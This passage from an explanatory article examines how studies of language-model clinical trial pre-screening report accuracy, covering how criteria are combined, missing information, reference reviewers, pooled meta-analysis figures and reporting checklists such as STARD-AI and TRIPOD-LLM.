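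Decisions about whole trials are usually better than this calculation suggests, because many errors on single criteria don't change the outcome. Den Hamer and colleagues' model correctly answered 72% of the criteria it was right to attempt. At that rate, hardly any trial would be free of errors, but the model still got 100 of 146 trials right (68%). An audit of VERDICT found faults in its formal versions of 20 out of 348 criteria (5.7%). If such faults were independent, about 41% of trials with nine criteria, the typical number in its test set, would contain at least one. Yet the researchers traced only ten wrong decisions out of 363 (2.8%) to faults of this kind. A score for single criteria therefore can't be converted into a score for trials, or the reverse, without the underlying answers.

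Recall can also differ between studies because of how they average results. Suppose a model finds 90 of the 100 patients eligible for one trial and one of the four eligible for another. Counting all patients together gives a recall of 88% (91/104), while calculating recall for each trial and averaging the two gives 58%. The 88% mostly reflects the larger trial, so the 58% would matter more to someone running several small trials.

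### Rules for combining criteria

TrialGPT labels each criterion separately, so the VERDICT researchers needed a rule to turn its labels into one decision per patient-trial pair. They tried four on development data:

1. The patient is eligible if every inclusion criterion is met.
2. The patient is eligible if a majority of the criteria are in her favour.
3. The patient is eligible if a score from TrialGPT's own formula exceeds a cutoff learned from data.
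4. The patient is eligible unless an inclusion criterion is clearly not met or an exclusion criterion clearly applies.

The permissive rule, number 4, performed best, so they used it in the main comparison. Three versions of Ruth and her three-criterion heart failure trial show how the rules can differ. The table omits the score rule because its result depends on the cutoff. A criterion counts in her favour only if the records clearly support it.

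| Ruth's records | All inclusion criteria met | Majority in her favour | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ejection fraction, dialysis not mentioned | Ineligible | Ineligible | Eligible |
| Ejection fraction 55%, no dialysis | Ineligible | Eligible | Ineligible |
| Ejection fraction 35%, dialysis last month | Eligible | Eligible | Ineligible |

Only the permissive rule keeps the version of Ruth with incomplete records and rejects the two who clearly fail. Taken literally, the rule about inclusion criteria ignores exclusions. The permissive rule suits pre-screening, but it also had an advantage in this test because the reference labels came from GPT-5, which generally left missing information for the screening visit to settle. A stricter reference might have favoured a stricter rule. The researchers saw the same pattern with another system, which scored better when they counted its "might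 be eligible" answers as eligible.

Even under the same rule, TrialGPT's recall on this benchmark was 0.71 with GPT-4o and 0.23 with GPT-4.1. Perhaps GPT-4.1 more often labelled an undocumented criterion as "not included", which is enough for the permissive rule to reject a patient. A recall figure for TrialGPT therefore means little without the name of the underlying model.

Some teams weight the criteria. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* describes a study by Gupta and colleagues in which giving important criteria more weight produced better matches for whole trials. Teams may choose different weights, so two teams with identical answers on every criterion could still report different recall.

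### Missing information and dropped cases

When VERDICT ran on GPT-5-mini, it disagreed with the official TREC labels on 59 of 363 pairs, for an accuracy of 84%. The researchers traced the cause of every disagreement. In 31 cases, VERDICT and the TREC assessors handled information missing from the record differently. In another 14, the assessors had called a trial relevant in a broader sense than strict eligibility. Ten came from misinterpreting the criteria, three from criteria that no chart could settle and one from an incomplete trial description. If VERDICT had followed the assessors' conventions in the first two groups, 45 cases in all, its accuracy would have been 96%, although changing conventions might also have created new disagreements.

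Clinicians also have to decide how to treat missing information. One clinician checked 32 of the GPT-5 labels, a sample that deliberately included many disputed ones, and at first disagreed with 15. After reading the reasoning behind those labels, the clinician changed four answers to match, kept one and called ten ambiguous. The ambiguous cases depended on whether information missing from the chart should disqualify the patient or be left for the screening visit. Cohen's kappa between the clinician's revised answers and the GPT-5 labels, reweighted to represent the whole test set, is 0.67 if an ambiguous case counts as half an agreement and 0.97 if it counts as a full one.

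Giving a model a rule for missing information doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. The researchers wrote an explicit policy and checked how often two other matching systems reached the decision it required. The systems did so in 63% to 70% of cases without seeing the policy, and in 65% to 68% with the policy in their instructions.

Researchers also lose cases before scoring. Den Hamer and colleagues left out 36 trials that their software couldn't process, and RECTIFIER's test set had overall decisions for only 1,509 of 1,894 patients. The VERDICT researchers drew 1,000 TREC pairs but scored only the 363 whose trials had a formal version. They scored every system on the same pairs, so the comparison between systems is fair. But if simple trials are easier to formalise, all the scores are higher than they would have been on the full 1,000.

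When few cases are missing, a reader can calculate the worst possible result. The GPT-5 labels cover 552 of 590 pairs, because a pair got a label only if all five runs of the model gave a definite verdict. An inconclusive verdict removed the pair from the test instead of counting as "ineligible". VERDICT with GPT-4.1 was right on 90.2% of the 552. Over all 590, its accuracy would be between 84% and 91%, depending on how it would have done on the missing 38. The exclusions by Haddad and colleagues hardly matter, because they removed only nine of 327 patients, five of them duplicates and four with a type of breast cancer that Watson did not support.

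### Invented records and real ones

The invented patients in VERDICT's main benchmark have records of about 70 words. Short records can raise or lower a score. They make the model's task easier because no detail, such as a mention of dialysis, is buried in a long chart, but they also leave many criteria unanswered, so the score depends more on the rule for missing information. The TREC descriptions are about twice as long, so they leave fewer criteria unanswered.

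VERDICT's F1 was 0.900 with GPT-4.1 on the shorter records and 0.828 with GPT-5-mini on the TREC records. The two evaluations used different underlying models and different sources of labels (GPT-5 and human assessors), so the difference in F1 doesn't show which records were harder.

Another problem with public test sets is that a model may have seen them in training. Garcia and colleagues cite a test of 51 models in which subtle changes to a public programming benchmark lowered scores by an average of 39.4%. The trial-matching review raises a related concern about a system trained on the 2021 and 2022 TREC collections and tested on the 2023 collection, which includes data from the earlier years.

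### Different reviewers and different questions

In the study by Haddad and colleagues, nurses at the Mayo Clinic set the reference. In an interview with Targeted Oncology (2025), the researcher Schlosser described a study that tested a research nurse and a language model against a consensus of clinicians. The model scored 95.73% and the nurse scored 88.09%.

The Mayo Clinic nurses also answered a narrower question than most reviewers do. They judged eligibility on four facts about each patient: whether the cancer had spread, whether treatment came before or after surgery, and two properties of the tumour. This is much easier than judging a patient against a full protocol, but two research coordinators who repeated the review on 38 patients reached kappas of only 0.60 and 0.77 with the nurses.

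Independent experts then examined the 25 patients on whom Watson and the nurses disagreed, out of the 201 whom Watson had processed without human help. They attributed seven of the disagreements to the nurses. Correcting those seven would raise Watson's accuracy from 87.6% to 91.0%, but Haddad and colleagues kept the original figure and listed the causes separately. (Their counts of false positives and false negatives appear to be swapped. The published recall and specificity require seven misses and 18 false alarms, while the paper lists the reverse.)

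Reviewers can also answer different questions about the same cases. The invented patients in VERDICT's main benchmark came from an older collection, whose judgements recorded whether someone would refer the patient to the trial. For 357 pairs, both the old referral judgements and the new GPT-5 eligibility labels exist:

| Original judgement | GPT-5 label: eligible | GPT-5 label: ineligible |
|---|---|---|
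| Would refer | 70 | 7 |
| May refer | 72 | 31 |
| Would not refer | 56 | 121 |

If we score the old judgements against the new labels as if they were a model's answers, counting "may refer" as yes, their precision is 0.79 and their recall is 0.72. If we count only "would refer" as yes, precision is 0.91 and recall is 0.35. Even so, the old judgements may all be correct, because a doctor can reasonably decline to refer an eligible patient.

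Other studies replace the eligibility question with a different one. *TrialMatchAI* includes a test on 52 people with metastatic cancer who had already been allocated to a trial, and credits the system for ranking each patient's actual trial highly. Other trials that might have suited the patient have no label, so this test can't measure precision in the usual sense.

*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* describes a tumour board's six-month use of TrialGPT 2.0. The system contributed 69% of the trial recommendations that the clinicians finally chose, and the number of patients with at least one recommendation rose by 90.9%. These results are useful to a hospital, but they aren't enough to calculate precision or recall. Precision also depends on the suggestions the clinicians turned down, and recall depends on suitable trials that neither the system nor the board found.

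### Pooled results

The trial-matching review did not pool the results of its 31 studies, which were selected from 126 articles. Four studies matched patients to single criteria, ten searched for trials for a patient, two searched for patients for a trial, one made yes-or-no decisions about pairs and 14 combined several of these tasks. The abstract counts 16 studies with synthetic data, 14 with real data and one with both, but the main text includes de-identified real records in the group of 16, so it is unclear how many studies used only synthetic data. Where teams had trained their own models, the labels came from past enrolments, the researchers' own matching or other language models. The review concludes that these differences limited comparison across studies, but it compares models within studies, where GPT-4 consistently did best among the models of its time.

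Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, did pool. They included 121 studies published between January 2018 and June 2024. They report a pooled precision of 0.84 and a pooled sensitivity of 0.80, which a hurried reader could take for the accuracy of AI pre-screening. These figures describe software that finds eligibility criteria in text, where a true positive is usually a phrase that matches a human annotation. The figures for patients are different:

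| Task | Pooled sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Finding eligibility criteria in text | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Sorting criteria into categories | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Screening patients | 0.91 | 0.22 to 1.00 across studies |
| Identifying groups of potential patients | 0.70 | 0.69 |

No single tool could produce the pooled figures for screening patients. Sensitivity is 0.91, specificity is 0.74 (confidence interval 0.33 to 0.94), and accuracy is 0.95. But accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of eligible and ineligible patients, so it can't exceed 0.91 here. With that sensitivity and specificity, the pooled F1 of 0.90 would require about 70% of the screened patients to be eligible. The figures probably conflict because different studies supplied different measures. Only 40% of the screening studies reported sensitivity, and fewer than 30% reported F1.

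Studies also use different references, which makes their results harder to compare. For screening, Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched "manual review or a clinical standard", which covers anything from one nurse to a specialist panel. Even equally good reviewers can produce different results when prevalence differs. Suppose two hospitals test the flawless model with such reviewers, one at 45% prevalence and the other at 7%. The measured recalls are 0.97 and 0.77, as before, and their average is 0.87. The model's true recall is 1 at both hospitals, so the whole shortfall comes from reviewer errors.

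Yin and colleagues report that I², their measure of heterogeneity, was consistently over 90%, which means that chance explains less than a tenth of the variation between results. They advise treating the pooled averages as descriptive summaries and warn that selective publication may have inflated some of them. A more useful meta-analysis would take studies that each scored two methods on the same patients against the same reference, and pool the differences between the two methods' scores. Errors in the reference would still shrink or distort those differences, but prevalence and the choice of reviewer would matter less.

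### Reading one strong result

In *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening*, Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues (2025) tested MSK-MATCH, a system built at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, across 731 patients and six breast cancer trials. Accuracy was 98.6%, sensitivity 98.4% and specificity 98.7%.

These figures come from a workflow in which the system decided 61.9% of cases alone and sent the other 38.1% to human reviewers. Its accuracy on the cases it decided alone was between 97.7%, if all the errors were among them, and 100%, if none were. Either result is excellent, but it applies only to cases the system classified as clear enough to decide. The human part of the workflow also has better support than in the 2023 study by den Hamer and colleagues, who assumed without testing that a physician would correct every wrong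 exclusion.

The reviewers worked from screens that the AI had filled in with its explanations, and their time per case fell from 20 minutes to 43 seconds. Patients had an average of 121 documents each, too many to read in 43 seconds. The reviewers probably checked the passages the AI picked out, and could have missed whatever it missed. The abstract doesn't say who set the reference. If other clinicians set it by reading full charts blind, the 98.6% already accounts for any such mistakes and is strong evidence. If it came from reviewers who had seen the AI's explanations, part of the 98.6% would be the system's agreement with itself.

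It doesn't give the share of eligible patients either. In principle, a reader can calculate the share from accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, but here the three are so close that, after rounding, it could be anything from almost zero to two thirds. Precision would be 0.97 if one third of patients were eligible, 0.85 if 7% were, and 0.43 if 1% were.

Rosenthal and colleagues' system is probably very good for these six trials at this hospital. Their figures can't show that it is better than RECTIFIER, because RECTIFIER's recall of 92.3% was measured on a different disease, with one expert as the reference and no human help on difficult cases.

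### What the reporting guidelines ask

STARD-AI (2025) adapts the STARD checklist for diagnostic studies to AI. As in the 2015 version, researchers should describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it, explain why they chose it, and state whether the people applying it knew the test's results. They should also explain how they handled missing and indeterminate results, and publish the table of right and wrong answers. The additions for AI mostly concern the data and the algorithm. TRIPOD-LLM (2025), a checklist for studies of language models, covers labelling in more detail. Researchers should report how many people labelled the data, what share had more than one labeller, how well the labellers agreed, and what instructions and experience they had.

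Both checklists cover what a study reports, not how well it was done. A study with one unblinded reviewer can comply by reporting this, which is still useful because readers can then discount the result.

The FDA's 2007 statistical guidance advises against the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" when a study compares a new test with something other than a reference standard. It recommends "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead, which are calculated the same way. If the reviewers in the Alzheimer's study didn't count as a reference standard, the model's positive percent agreement with them would be 9/11, or 82%, and its negative percent agreement would be 135/138, or 98%. The guidance also says that discarding equivocal results is inappropriate. In pre-screening, those would include "unknown".

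A reference standard is the best available method, and it is debatable whether clinician review qualifies. For a large group of patients, most of whom will never have a screening visit, a careful panel reading full charts may well be the best method available. A single reviewer who marks a model's answers is harder to defend as a reference standard, because blind labelling by two people is available and better. "Percent agreement" is the more accurate term when there is only a single reviewer. Garcia and colleagues add that researchers must account for variation between experts when they set a reference standard.

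Using the term "agreement" instead of precision and recall does not make studies more comparable. Two studies can both report 82% positive agreement even if their reviewers would have disagreed with each other. The choice of term matters less than a description of the reviewers, cases and rules each study used.

### What a study should report

A reader could compare pre-screening studies far more safely if each one reported:

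- the number of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives, separately for each trial, with confidence intervals for the measures calculated from them
- how the researchers chose the cases, what share were eligible, and what share they expect in routine use
- who labelled the cases, with what experience, how often they agreed before any discussion, and whether they had seen the model's answers
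- what "eligible" meant, including whether reviewers used the full protocol and how they treated missing information
- whether each score refers to criteria, patient-trial pairs or a workflow with human help, and how the researchers combined criteria into one decision
- how many cases they dropped, at what stage, and the best and worst results those cases could have produced
- whether the records were real or invented, and exactly which model and version produced the answers
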